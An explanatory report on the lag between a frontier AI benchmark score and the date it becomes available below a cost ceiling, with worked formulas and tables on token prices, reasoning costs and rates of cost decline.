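# How long it takes for a top AI benchmark score to become cheap

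## The lag defined: a score, a cost ceiling and the months between them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. GPQA Diamond, for instance, has doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, has thirty problems a year, each answered with a whole number from 0 to 999. Developers publish scores on such tests when they release a model, and outside groups rerun the tests. The frontier score is the highest score any model has reached by a given date, whatever the run cost.

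Models that set a frontier score are often expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites a late-2024 figure that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Cheaper models tend to reach the same scores later. The lag is the number of months between the first time a model reaches a score at any cost and the first time a model reaches it at or below a stated cost, called the cost ceiling. Measuring the lag requires a cost per question, which depends on how providers charge.

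### Tokens, prices and the cost of a question

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes as small chunks of a few letters or a short word. Providers set one price per million tokens for input (the question and anything sent along with it) and usually a higher one for output. After a price cut in July 2026, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026), while Anthropic's cheapest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost $1 for input and $5 for output.

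The cost of one question is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price. A model's cost per task on a benchmark is the average of this cost over all the questions, which is essentially the definition in *Artificial Effort* (2026). For a question with 500 input tokens, an answer costs about $0.0061 if Luna writes 5,000 tokens and $0.0030 if Haiku writes 500 (calculated from the list prices above, with invented token counts). Haiku's answer costs half as much even though its price per output token is about four times Luna's.

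Differences of this size in token count are now common because of reasoning models. OpenAI released its first in late 2024, and other developers followed. Developers train these models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and providers bill those steps as output even when the buyer never sees them. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested one small model, Qwen-4B, with reasoning off and on. With reasoning off, it averaged 1,943 tokens a question and got 53.0% right; with reasoning on, it averaged 8,728 tokens and got 77.1% right. At the same price per token, the higher score therefore cost about four and a half times as much. Across the reasoning runs in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost.

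Token prices are therefore a poor guide to what a task will cost. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports Chen and colleagues' finding that ranking by list price reversed the ranking by actual cost in roughly a third of 336 comparisons. Tokens can also become more expensive while the task becomes cheaper. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at a low setting needed about 5 million in December. Epoch estimates that the cost fell roughly threefold. Since the token count fell 8.6-fold, each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token (calculated from Epoch's rounded figures).

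Cost per task is an average, and the cost of individual tasks can vary widely. When Moon ran Claude Fable 5, a large Anthropic model, once on each AIME 2026 problem, the mean cost was $0.216, the median was $0.105 and the most expensive problem cost $1.99. Cost per task also depends on the model's reasoning effort, which providers let users adjust. According to *Exstill* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averages 67.1% on a group of eight reasoning benchmarks at effort 25 and 76.3% at effort 100, where it writes about two and a half times as many output tokens. But in the cost analysis of *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), OpenAI's Astra cost a median of 5.3 times as much at maximum effort as at medium effort on the same task and scored no higher.

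The launch cost of a score is the cost per task at which a model first reached it. If someone tests a new model only at maximum effort, and a lower setting would have scored as well, the recorded launch cost is too high, and a lag may appear in the data that no buyer had to wait through.

### From a cost to a lag

Write s for a score and B for a cost ceiling. The lag is

The lag L(s, B), for a benchmark score s and a cost ceiling B, is the number of months between the first date on which a model scores s or more at any cost and the first date on which a model scores s or more at cost B or less.

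The formula uses "s or more" because two models seldom get exactly the same score. The two dates usually belong to different models, often from different companies, and the definition assumes a buyer who will use whichever available model reaches the score most cheaply at each date. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman also look for the cheapest model that reaches a given score in an Epoch AI report of September 2026. The lowest costs of reaching every score on a single day form a curve, the cost-score frontier, and the lag is the time it takes for that curve to drop to the ceiling at score s.

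A score can become cheaper without a new model. Willison notes that Luna's input price was the same as Haiku's before the July cut, so it fell from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens. Every score that Luna could reach became cheaper that day. One of them was 51, which GPT-5.4, an earlier full-sized OpenAI model, had needed its extra-high setting to reach. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, relayed the observation that Luna now matched that score at maximum effort. Cost here means what the buyer pays. It can fall because the provider has found savings or accepted a thinner margin, and the lag is measured the same way in either case.

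For example, suppose four models, A to D, take the same benchmark. To keep the arithmetic simple, only output tokens count toward the cost.

| Model | Released | Score | Tokens per question | Price per million tokens | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 40% | 5,000 | $10 | $0.05 |
| B | September 2024 | 60% | 50,000 | $40 | $2.00 |
| C | June 2025 | 60% | 40,000 | $2 | $0.08 |
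| D | December 2025 | 80% | 600,000 | $10 | $6.00 |

In this example, the ceiling is $0.10 a question and the present is October 2026. Model A reached 40% for $0.05, already under the ceiling, so the lag at 40% is zero. Model B reached 60% for $2.00 in September 2024, and Model C reached it for $0.08 in June 2025, so the lag at 60% is nine months. Model D reached 80% for $6.00 in December 2025, and no model has since done so for $0.10 or less. The lag at 80% should therefore be recorded as at least ten months, rather than as ten months, and 80% is an unmatched score (a right-censored observation, in statistical terms). Dropping unmatched scores from an average makes lags look shorter than they are.

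A score has a lag even if no model scored exactly that. B was the first model to reach 50%, so the lag for 50% also runs from September 2024 to June 2025. The same is true of every score above 40% and up to 60%.

### Choosing the ceiling

The nine months and the zero above depend on a ceiling of ten cents per question, and other ceilings are just as defensible. The next table shows the same four models under five kinds of ceiling, assuming that a human specialist would charge $40 per question and that only A has published weights and is small enough to run on one graphics card.

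| Ceiling | Lag at 40% | Lag at 60% | Lag at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 per question | 0 | 9 months | at least 10 months |
| $10 per million tokens | 0 | 9 months | 0 |
| One-twentieth of the launch cost | at least 33 months | 9 months | at least 10 months |
| One-tenth of the specialist's fee ($4) | 0 | 0 | at least 10 months |
| One graphics card | 0 | at least 25 months | at least 10 months |

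A ceiling in dollars per million tokens puts the lag at 80% at zero, because D's tokens cost no more than A's, although D uses so many that each question costs $6. Researchers have used this kind of ceiling anyway because past list prices are public and can be dated, while most token counts are not. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) does account for token use, multiplying posted prices by the output tokens each model uses on a fixed test suite. But two-thirds of its per-task observations rely on token counts measured after the dates to which they apply, and the resulting series cannot show whether costs rose or fell. An earlier Epoch AI analysis priced fixed scores on six benchmarks in dollars per million tokens. Epoch AI has since conceded that this is not ideal evidence on falling costs, partly because it leaves out reasoning models.

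A ceiling in dollars per task avoids the problem. Gundlach and colleagues computed the cost of running whole benchmarks by multiplying tokens by price, then tracked the best score available under several fixed budgets. On AIME, they found that a model with a $0.10 budget roughly matched what a $1.00 model had achieved three months earlier. That gap is very nearly a lag, but it runs from one budget to a smaller one, so the full lag would also include any wait between a record set at unlimited cost and the $1.00 model that matched it.

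Some authors prefer cost per success. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* recommends dividing the full cost of the work, including staff time, review and retries, by the number of tasks that met the required standard. The measure suits OpenAI, which sells both expensive and cheap models and argues that a frontier model can be the better bargain. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) also combines success rate and model cost in a single figure. Cost per success is the better measure for comparing models with very different scores, but it changes little for the lag, where the score is fixed. If that score is 50%, any model that just reaches it costs twice as much per correct answer as per question, so a ceiling of $0.20 per correct answer is equivalent to a ceiling of $0.10 per question.

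The cost ceiling can also be set as a share of what a person would charge for the same work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the cost of running models is rising for two separate reasons: models now complete larger tasks, which would also take a human longer, and they may use more computing relative to the human's cost on a given task. A ceiling tied to human pay rises with the size of the task, so only the second kind of increase can push a model over it. Suppose a model does a one-hour job for $5 that a person does for $50, and a hundred-hour job for $500 that a person does for $5,000. If the ceiling is a tenth of the human price, both jobs are affordable from the first day. If it is a flat $5, the longer job stays too expensive, perhaps for years, although the model charges the same fraction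 of the human price for both.

A single graphics card, unlike the other ceilings, limits which models can run rather than the price per question. The model must be open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its parameters, and it must fit in the card's memory. Longer reasoning uses some extra electricity, but mostly it makes the owner wait. A small reasoning model can therefore stay under this ceiling while reasoning at a length that a buyer would have to pay for by the token.

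The remaining option is to set the ceiling as a fraction of the launch cost. Under this ceiling, a five-cent question in the table still counts as expensive, and the 40% score has gone at least 33 months without becoming twenty times cheaper. The lag can never be zero. If costs fall at the same rate, the lag is also the same whatever the launch cost. In a hypothetical from Epoch AI, the first AI able to reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model does it for $50,000, and costs fall tenfold a year, so the same work costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Two later feats, invented here for comparison, have launch costs of $500,000 and $5 million. If their costs also fall tenfold a year, all three feats have the same lag.

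| Launch cost | Months until one-tenth of launch cost | Months until $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 12 | 12 |
| $500,000 | 12 | 24 |
| $5,000,000 | 12 | 36 |

Every row is calculated using the same tenfold decline in cost a year. If "cheap" means a tenth of the launch cost, each feat becomes cheap in exactly a year, but if it means $5,000, each takes a year longer than the one before. So two people could look at the same history and correctly report, one that the lag is steady and the other that it is getting longer.

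Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-setting model on their benchmarks has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, so the choice between a fixed dollar ceiling and a fractional one matters. People budget in dollars, which makes the fixed ceiling the natural measure of what has become affordable. The fractional ceiling is more useful for diagnosing why the lag has changed. If the lag to a fixed sum has grown while the lag to a tenth of the launch cost has not, then the later records started out more expensive and their costs fell as fast as before.

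### What it means for peak and affordable capability to diverge

On a chart of benchmark scores over time, one line shows the frontier score, or peak capability, and another shows the best score available under the cost ceiling, or affordable capability. The lag at a score s is the horizontal distance between the two lines at height s.

If the lag is the same at every score level, the affordable line is the peak line moved to the right, and the two are not diverging, however high the peak climbs. They diverge if later or higher scores take longer to become cheap under the same kind of ceiling, and converge if they take less time. Showing either requires at least two lags, from different dates or score levels, because a single lag, even a very long one, is no evidence either way. Recent scores that have not yet been matched under the ceiling have to stay in the comparison, with the time elapsed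 so far as their minimum lag.

Each new record on a benchmark is higher than the last, but a later record on a different benchmark may not be. A score of 30% on a new, very hard test may come years after 90% on an old one, and there is no agreed way to say which shows greater capability. Researchers replace old benchmarks as top scores approach the maximum, so comparing lags from 2023 with lags from 2026 will often mean comparing different tests, which makes any trend less certain than it looks.

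Many published comparisons measure the vertical distance, which is how many points separate two groups of models on a single day. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), for example, puts the best closed-weight model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) 3.3% ahead of the best open-weight model in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. This gap can widen without open models falling further behind in time. Suppose the affordable line always trails the peak by exactly twelve months. If the peak rises 10 points in one year and 30 in the next, the gap grows from 10 points to 30. If the peak then gets close to 100% and stalls for a year, the gap shrinks to almost nothing. The lag on every earlier score is still twelve months. Turning the Stanford figures into a lag would require finding the date when a closed model first reached the best open model's March 2026 score, then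 counting the months from that date to the open model's release.

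## How launch cost and the rate of cost decline set the lag

The length of the lag depends on how far above the ceiling a record starts and how fast its cost falls. Let C be the launch cost of a score, B the cost ceiling and d the annual decline factor, so that the same score costs C/d after one year and C/d² after two. After t years it costs C/dᵗ. The lag ends when this equals B, that is, when dᵗ = C/B. Taking logarithms and multiplying by twelve to turn years into months gives

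L = 12 × ln(C/B) / ln(d),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If C is already at or below B, the lag is zero. Only the ratio of C to B matters, so a $50 record takes as long to reach a $5 ceiling as a 50-cent record takes to reach a 5-cent one. For records that start at 10 and 100 times the ceiling, the formula gives these lags in months:

| Launch cost | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
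| 10 times the ceiling | 17.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| 100 times the ceiling | 34.3 | 24.0 | 21.5 |

In February 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI put the decline in cost at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that Epoch AI later measured a 13-fold annual decline on five benchmarks. Reports often quote the same rate by the quarter. A 13-fold annual decline is a fall of about 47% a quarter, which leaves about 7.9% of the cost after four quarters.

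The formula describes the wait after a record but cannot predict when the record will come. It also applies one value of d to every score. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, that would be right if each new generation of models matched every score of the last one at the same fraction of the cost. METR sees reason to think that new models instead make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. The rate of cost decline for easy scores may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for hard ones.

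### When launch costs rise

Suppose that launch costs grow by a factor g each year, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 3 to 18. A record set T years from now then has a launch cost of C × gᵀ, and its lag in years is

[ln(C/B) + T × ln(g)] / ln(d).

Each year that passes before a record is set adds ln(g)/ln(d) years to its lag. Two records set a year apart therefore become cheap 1 + ln(g)/ln(d) years apart, and affordable capability moves at ln(d) / (ln(d) + ln(g)) of the frontier's pace. With d = 10:

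| Yearly growth in launch cost (g) | Extra lag for each later year's record | Affordable pace as a share of the frontier's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | none | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5.7 months | 0.68 |
| 10 | 12.0 months | 0.50 |
| 18 | 15.1 months | 0.44 |

If g is 3 and this year's record costs ten times the ceiling at launch, its lag is 12 months. Next year's record launches at thirty times the ceiling and has a lag of about 18 months, and the following year's has a lag of about 23. Over five years, buyers who stay under the ceiling get about 3.4 years of frontier progress, or about 2.2 years if g is 18. Progress is measured in years here because benchmark points are not evenly spaced in difficulty.

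Under a fixed dollar ceiling, the lag grows even when costs fall as fast as launch costs rise. In the row for g = 10, each record takes a year longer than the last to reach the ceiling. The lag stays constant only if launch costs stop growing or the decline keeps getting faster. If g = 3 and this year's record launches at ten times the ceiling, a constant 12-month lag requires d to be 10 for this year's record, 30 for next year's and 90 for the one after.

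A ceiling that rises with launch costs also keeps the lag constant. If launch costs and a buyer's budget both triple every year, a record that starts at ten times the budget always takes about eight months to become affordable, because the budget rises while the cost falls. A ceiling tied to human pay can have the same effect if records cost more because the tasks have become longer.

Launch costs rise partly because developers can get a higher score by letting a model reason for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the trade-off between reasoning and training from OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. As Denain recounts the argument, 100 times more reasoning raised the AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Ord concluded that matching the gain from reasoning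 would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Training is a one-off expense, but buyers pay for reasoning on every question, so Ord expected the added expense to last. If costs fall tenfold a year (d = 10), a hundredfold difference in cost means the 80% score reaches any given cost ceiling two years after the 20% score.

Denain replies that the burden is temporary because the cost of a fixed score falls so fast. He also distrusts the 10,000 figure because it relies on slopes read from a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis. Ord's claim is mainly about g and Denain's is mainly about d. Both can be right, in which case every record eventually becomes cheap, but each takes longer than the last.

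Repeated attempts can raise launch costs even faster. METR quotes Kapoor and colleagues on AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for writing programs, which solved over 15% of its problems with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. If each retry costs the same, that doubling of the score multiplies the cost by 1,000, which adds three years to the lag at d = 10. A better model that solved the problems in a handful of attempts could immediately eliminate most of that wait.

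### When the decline slows, or comes in steps

Epoch AI's measurement suggests that the cost decline slows as a score ages, whereas the calculations so far have kept d constant. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that, on average across the five benchmarks, the cost of a score fell 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when the score was new and 32% a quarter (about 4.7-fold a year) two years later. The next table compares a constant 13-fold annual decline with one that slows steadily (in logarithms) from 66% to 32% a quarter over the first two years and then stays at 32%.

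| Launch cost | Lag at a constant 13-fold decline | Lag when the decline slows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the ceiling | 10.8 months | 7.1 months |
| 100 times the ceiling | 21.5 months | 16.4 months |
| 1,000 times the ceiling | 32.3 months | 32.2 months |
| 10,000 times the ceiling | 43.1 months | 50.1 months |

When the cost decline slows, moderately expensive records become cheap sooner than the average rate implies, and very expensive ones later. Rising launch costs also lengthen the lag more. If launch costs triple each year, a record set one year later takes about 5 months longer to become cheap when costs fall at a constant 13-fold a year, but about 8.5 months longer once the decline has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. The bottom row is the least certain, since Epoch AI had only about three years of data and the slowdown appeared in three of the five benchmarks.

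The lowest cost of reaching a score falls in steps rather than along a smooth curve, because it stays the same until a developer releases a cheaper model or cuts a price. *The Price of Intelligence* gives an example in which three similarly priced models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 4 enter the market at periods 0, 4 and 8. The price per unit of capability drops at each entry and stays flat in between. In the same paper's data, the average posted price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by about 7% a year, so the entire decline in quality-adjusted price came from more capable models. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports that in Epoch AI's results, the cost fell steadily on some tasks, while on others it stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

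Because costs fall in steps, a small change in the cost ceiling can change an individual lag by months. Suppose a score launches at $1.00 a task and costs fall tenfold a year, but only through new releases every five months. The score then costs $0.38 from month 5, $0.147 from month 10 and $0.056 from month 15. A ceiling of $0.15 gives a lag of 10 months, and a ceiling of $0.14 gives a lag of 15, whereas the smooth formula gives 9.9 and 10.2. Someone comparing the two stepped lags could easily mistake the five-month difference for a trend.

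Estimating a rate of decline from a single step is just as risky. Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* reports that the cost of GPT-5.4-level performance fell 13-fold in four months. At that rate, the cost would fall about 2,200-fold in a year. But the four months end just after a large price cut, and a measurement taken the week before would have shown a much slower rate. Lags from many scores, or a line fitted to the whole history of one score, are safer evidence.

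### Why recent lags look shorter than they are

A plot of completed lags against the dates of the records will tend to slope downward even if lags are not getting shorter, because recent records have had less time to become cheap. A record set in 2023 has had more than three years, so the plot includes both quick and slow cases from that year, but a record set early in 2026 can appear only if it became cheap within months.

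Imagine that developers set two records each January, an easy one that always takes 6 months to become cheap and a hard one that always takes 30. In October 2026 the data look like this:

| Records set in | Lag of the easy record | Lag of the hard record | Average of completed lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 6 months | 30 months | 18 months |
| January 2024 | 6 months | 30 months | 18 months |
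| January 2025 | 6 months | at least 21 months | 6 months |
| January 2026 | 6 months | at least 9 months | 6 months |

The lag is constant by construction, but it appears to fall by two-thirds in the last column. Treating the time elapsed so far as the final lag does not solve the problem, since the averages for 2025 and 2026 would then be 13.5 and 7.5 months.

The simplest remedy is to report the unmatched scores with their minimum lags, as the third column does. Readers can then compare the records at an age that all of them have reached. One of the two records from each year had become cheap within nine months, so there is no sign that the lag changed from year to year.

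Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for trials that end while some patients are still alive, extends this comparison to every age. Its standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, takes the scores that are still expensive just before each age and calculates the share that become cheap at that age. A score that is still expensive when last observed counts up to that age, then leaves the calculation without being counted as having become cheap. In the example, four of the eight records became cheap at 6 months, leaving half still expensive. The record from January 2026 drops out at 9 months and the one from January 2025 at 21. The remaining two both became cheap at 30 months. The estimate is therefore that half of all records take 6 months and half take 30, which gives the correct average of 18 months. Averaging only the six completed lags gives 14.

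The method works if the scores that drop out are no different from those that remain, and here they drop out only because they are recent. If hard records now take longer to become cheap than they used to, pooling all the years will hide it, so a test for a trend has to estimate early and late records separately or include the launch date in the model. Scores on the same benchmark are also not independent. A single cheap model may match 60%, 65% and 70% on the same day, and counting these as three observations would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

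### What makes a fixed score cheaper

The cost of answering a question is roughly the number of tokens the model uses, times the number of parameters used for each token, times the cost of running each parameter, times the seller's markup. The annual decline factor is the product of the declines in all four. For example, halving both the tokens and the markup makes a question four times cheaper.

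Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate these causes in an earlier analysis of prices from mid-2025. They think the number of active parameters matters most for the price of serving a model. The arithmetic a chip does for each token and the data it fetches from memory both grow in proportion to that number. Developers can reduce it with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token, or through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. Denain notes that once a frontier model writes good reasoning, a developer can train a smaller and cheaper model to imitate it. Some delay is unavoidable because the expensive model has to exist first.

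Distillation may also speed itself up. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that as models become cheaper to run, the reasoning text needed for distillation becomes much cheaper to produce. The analysis notes that its data do not directly show this loop.

Denain sees two limits to distillation. He thinks a model below some number of parameters is probably too small to be a capable general agent, however its developers train it. If shrinking models had supplied a factor of three in a tenfold yearly decline and then stopped, d would drop to about 3.3, and the lag for a record at ten times the ceiling would grow from 12 months to 23. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle to him, and they tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, a small model can match a larger model's benchmark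 score well before it can match its work, so the lag is longer for useful work than for the score.

Shorter reasoning uses fewer tokens. Denain gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic made much less wordy than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The saving can come with a higher price per token, as it did on FrontierMath.

Faster serving lowers the cost of running each parameter. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which takes less time than writing them one by one. Other methods store intermediate results so the chip does not recompute them for every token, or compress those stored results. Latent Space reports that OpenAI has published findings on how GPT-5.6 improved its own serving. Gundlach and colleagues found that input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices. Reasoning counts as output, so reasoning models may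 have gained less from such work up to 2025 than other models did.

Better chips explain only a small part of the decline. The performance that a dollar buys has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate alone, a record score that cost ten times the ceiling would take almost six years to become cheap. If costs fell 13-fold a year, chips would account for a factor of 1.49 and everything else for a factor of about 8.7. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

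That figure may understate the chips' contribution to serving, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If performance per dollar for this kind of work grew faster by the same ratio, it would have risen about 2.6-fold a year. Even then, most of a 13-fold decline would have to come from something other than the chips.

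Thinner margins lower the price without lowering the provider's cost. PYMNTS reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. Margins differ from the other causes because competition can remove them only once. If a record-setting model launches at four times the cost of serving it and competition removes the whole markup, the price falls fourfold. At a tenfold yearly decline, the score becomes affordable about seven months sooner. After that, the price can fall only as fast as the cost. Epoch AI offers a similar explanation for the slowdown in older scores, that a new capability commands a premium until competitors catch up, but Pplware notes that Epoch AI did not test it.

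Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effect of margins by studying only open-weight models, which any company can serve and which should therefore sell for little more than they cost to run. Using the cheapest provider of each model, they tracked the price of reaching a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The price of the cheapest models at each level fell 7- to 28-fold a year, with an average of about 12-fold. A regression on all the open models gave declines of 3- to 4-fold for output and blended prices. They attribute much of the 100- to 1,000-fold declines that others had reported for the whole market to competition and other non-technical causes. Their method assumes that the cheapest price is close to cost, but they acknowledge that many providers may also be charging for speed.

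How quickly competitors appear depends in part on how much it costs to train a matching model. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. They used models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. An analysis from late 2025 covered models released from 2023 to 2025 and also counted improvements in later stages of training. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, its author fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with the least training compute to date. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold. At threefold a year, a competitor would wait about 25 months before it could match a model using a tenth of the training compute. The wait is about 10 months at 16-fold and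 under 7 months at 60-fold.

These estimates are shaky. The decline was about twofold a year at one level of the index and about 30,000-fold a year at another. At the second level, xAI's Grok 3 set the starting point with an unusually large training run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with a much smaller one. The analyst personally estimated a 20-fold decline a year, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200. Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same method in 2025, got a median of about tenfold with a range from 2 to 400, and considered it unreliable.

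Cheaper training also does not guarantee cheaper answers, because recent models partly make up for less training compute by reasoning for longer. The late-2025 analysis gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. But it cost more to use because its tokens cost about the same and it wrote many more of them.

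## Studies of price per token at a fixed score

Three analyses from late 2024 and early 2025 measured how fast the price per token fell at a fixed benchmark score. Claims that AI becomes ten times, or several hundred times, cheaper every year come from these analyses. Reasoning models have since made the method obsolete, but the data still show how long two well-known scores took to become cheap.

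### The three analyses

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an investor's analysis written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that the price per token at a fixed score fell about tenfold a year. Appenzeller used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing earns about 25%, and looked up old prices in the Internet Archive. Where input and output prices differed, he took their unweighted average. In November 2021, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public, the cheapest model scoring at least 42 cost $60 per million tokens. By November 2024, the cheapest was Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B, at $0.06, a thousandfold decline in three years. At a score of 83, the price had fallen about 62-fold since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, or roughly 12-fold a year.

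He covered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and he warned that developers can train on MMLU's questions, by accident or on purpose. OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3 in June 2020, at the same $60 price, so counting from then would add about 17 months to any lag for GPT-3's score.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of that year's AI Index, tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 scored 64.8 on MMLU at $20 per million tokens in November 2022. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B beat that score at $0.07 per million tokens in October 2024. The chapter describes this as a more than 280-fold fall in about 18 months, but those dates are 22 months apart. Using 22 months lowers the annual rate of decline from about 43-fold to about 21-fold.

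The third analysis, which Epoch AI published in March 2025, includes the same two prices, so the Stanford figure adds no independent evidence. Epoch AI used six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two sets of mathematics problems, the coding test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, which rates chatbots by having people vote between two answers. Epoch AI treated each record score on a benchmark as a threshold. For each threshold, it listed every later model that met it at a lower price than any before, and fitted a line to the logarithm of those prices over time. The prices blend three parts input to one part output, so GPT-4's launch prices of $30 for input and $60 for output become $37.50.

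Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. Most of the difference between these rates and Appenzeller's tenfold a year comes from the choice of test. On MMLU, Epoch AI's fitted line falls about 12-fold a year at GPT-3's score and about 16-fold at GPT-4's (calculated from its fitted prices).

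### Lags for GPT-3.5-level and GPT-4-level scores

Epoch AI reported how fast prices fell, and its data include the date and price of each new cheapest model. This report uses those data to calculate the lags in the table, which are the number of months, rounded to the nearest month, until a score was available at or below each of three token-price ceilings.

| Score | First reached | $10 | $1 | $0.20 |
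|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 level, MMLU 64.8 | November 2022, $20 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| GPT-4 level, MMLU 86 | March 2023, $37.50 | 14 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo level, Arena 1106 | March 2023, $2 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-4 level, Arena 1186 | March 2023, $37.50 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-4 level, GPQA Diamond 33% | March 2023, $37.50 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| GPT-4 level, HumanEval 67% | March 2023, $37.50 | 3 | 8 | 16 |

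The higher level took longer to reach the price ceilings on both benchmarks that allow a comparison. On MMLU it took about a year longer at the $10 and $1 ceilings and six months longer at $0.20. On Chatbot Arena it took a year longer at $10 but almost no longer at $0.20, because cheap models released within a month of each other in spring 2024 met both levels. The fitted price on MMLU fell about 16-fold a year at both levels, so there is no sign that GPT-4's score got cheaper more slowly once a model had reached it. Its price started higher and fell in larger, less frequent steps.

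One of those steps may be missing. Epoch AI's data include DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 in December 2024, but not its MMLU score. If it scored 86 or more, GPT-4's lag at the $1 ceiling would be 21 months.

How long GPT-4-level performance took to become cheap depends heavily on the test. On HumanEval, the lag to $10 was three months, because the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71%, above GPT-4's 67%. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo models scored 68%, compared with GPT-4's 86%. GPQA Diamond is also a weak test of GPT-4's level, because the 33% score used for GPT-4 is not far above guessing. That score is also an assumption, since Epoch AI had no result for the original GPT-4 and used that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. MMLU and Arena are better guides, and on those the lag to $1 was 13 to 23 months.

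Later records became cheap sooner, but the 2024 examples overrepresent fast price declines. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 53% on GPQA Diamond at $7.50, and seven months later a model matched it for $0.12. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 56%, from June 2024, fell below $1 in six months and below $0.20 in less than eight. Epoch AI fitted a trend line only where at least four models had successively set the lowest price, and its data end in February 2025, so a 2024 record could qualify only if its price had already fallen several times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's MMLU score of 88, for instance, has no trend line.

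### Why higher scores seemed to fall faster

In Epoch AI's data, prices fell slowest, about ninefold a year, for performance at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fastest for performance at the level of GPT-4o. The data support a more mundane explanation for this than a general rule that harder abilities get cheap faster.

By the end of the period, the cheapest model at each of the 21 thresholds cost between $0.07 and $0.18 per million tokens. The first models to reach those thresholds had launched at $2 to $60. The price of GPT-3's score had nearly three years to fall to that range, while the price of GPT-4o's had less than one, and the price of GPT-3.5 Turbo's started close to it. Because all the prices ended in the same low range, a score first reached recently at a high price necessarily shows a steep decline.

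When Epoch AI dropped all data from before January 2024, the median price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, and rates rose even at score levels first reached before 2024. So prices began falling faster across the market, and newer score levels had more of their history in the faster period. Gundlach and colleagues attributed much of the steepest decline to competition. They found no difference in the rate of decline between score levels among open-weight models, and suspected that lower scores would have shown the same steep fall if their data had gone back further. They also noticed that the decline across all models was already slowing towards the open-weight rate. Epoch AI looked for clear evidence that shrinking profit margins explained the price drops and did not find it.

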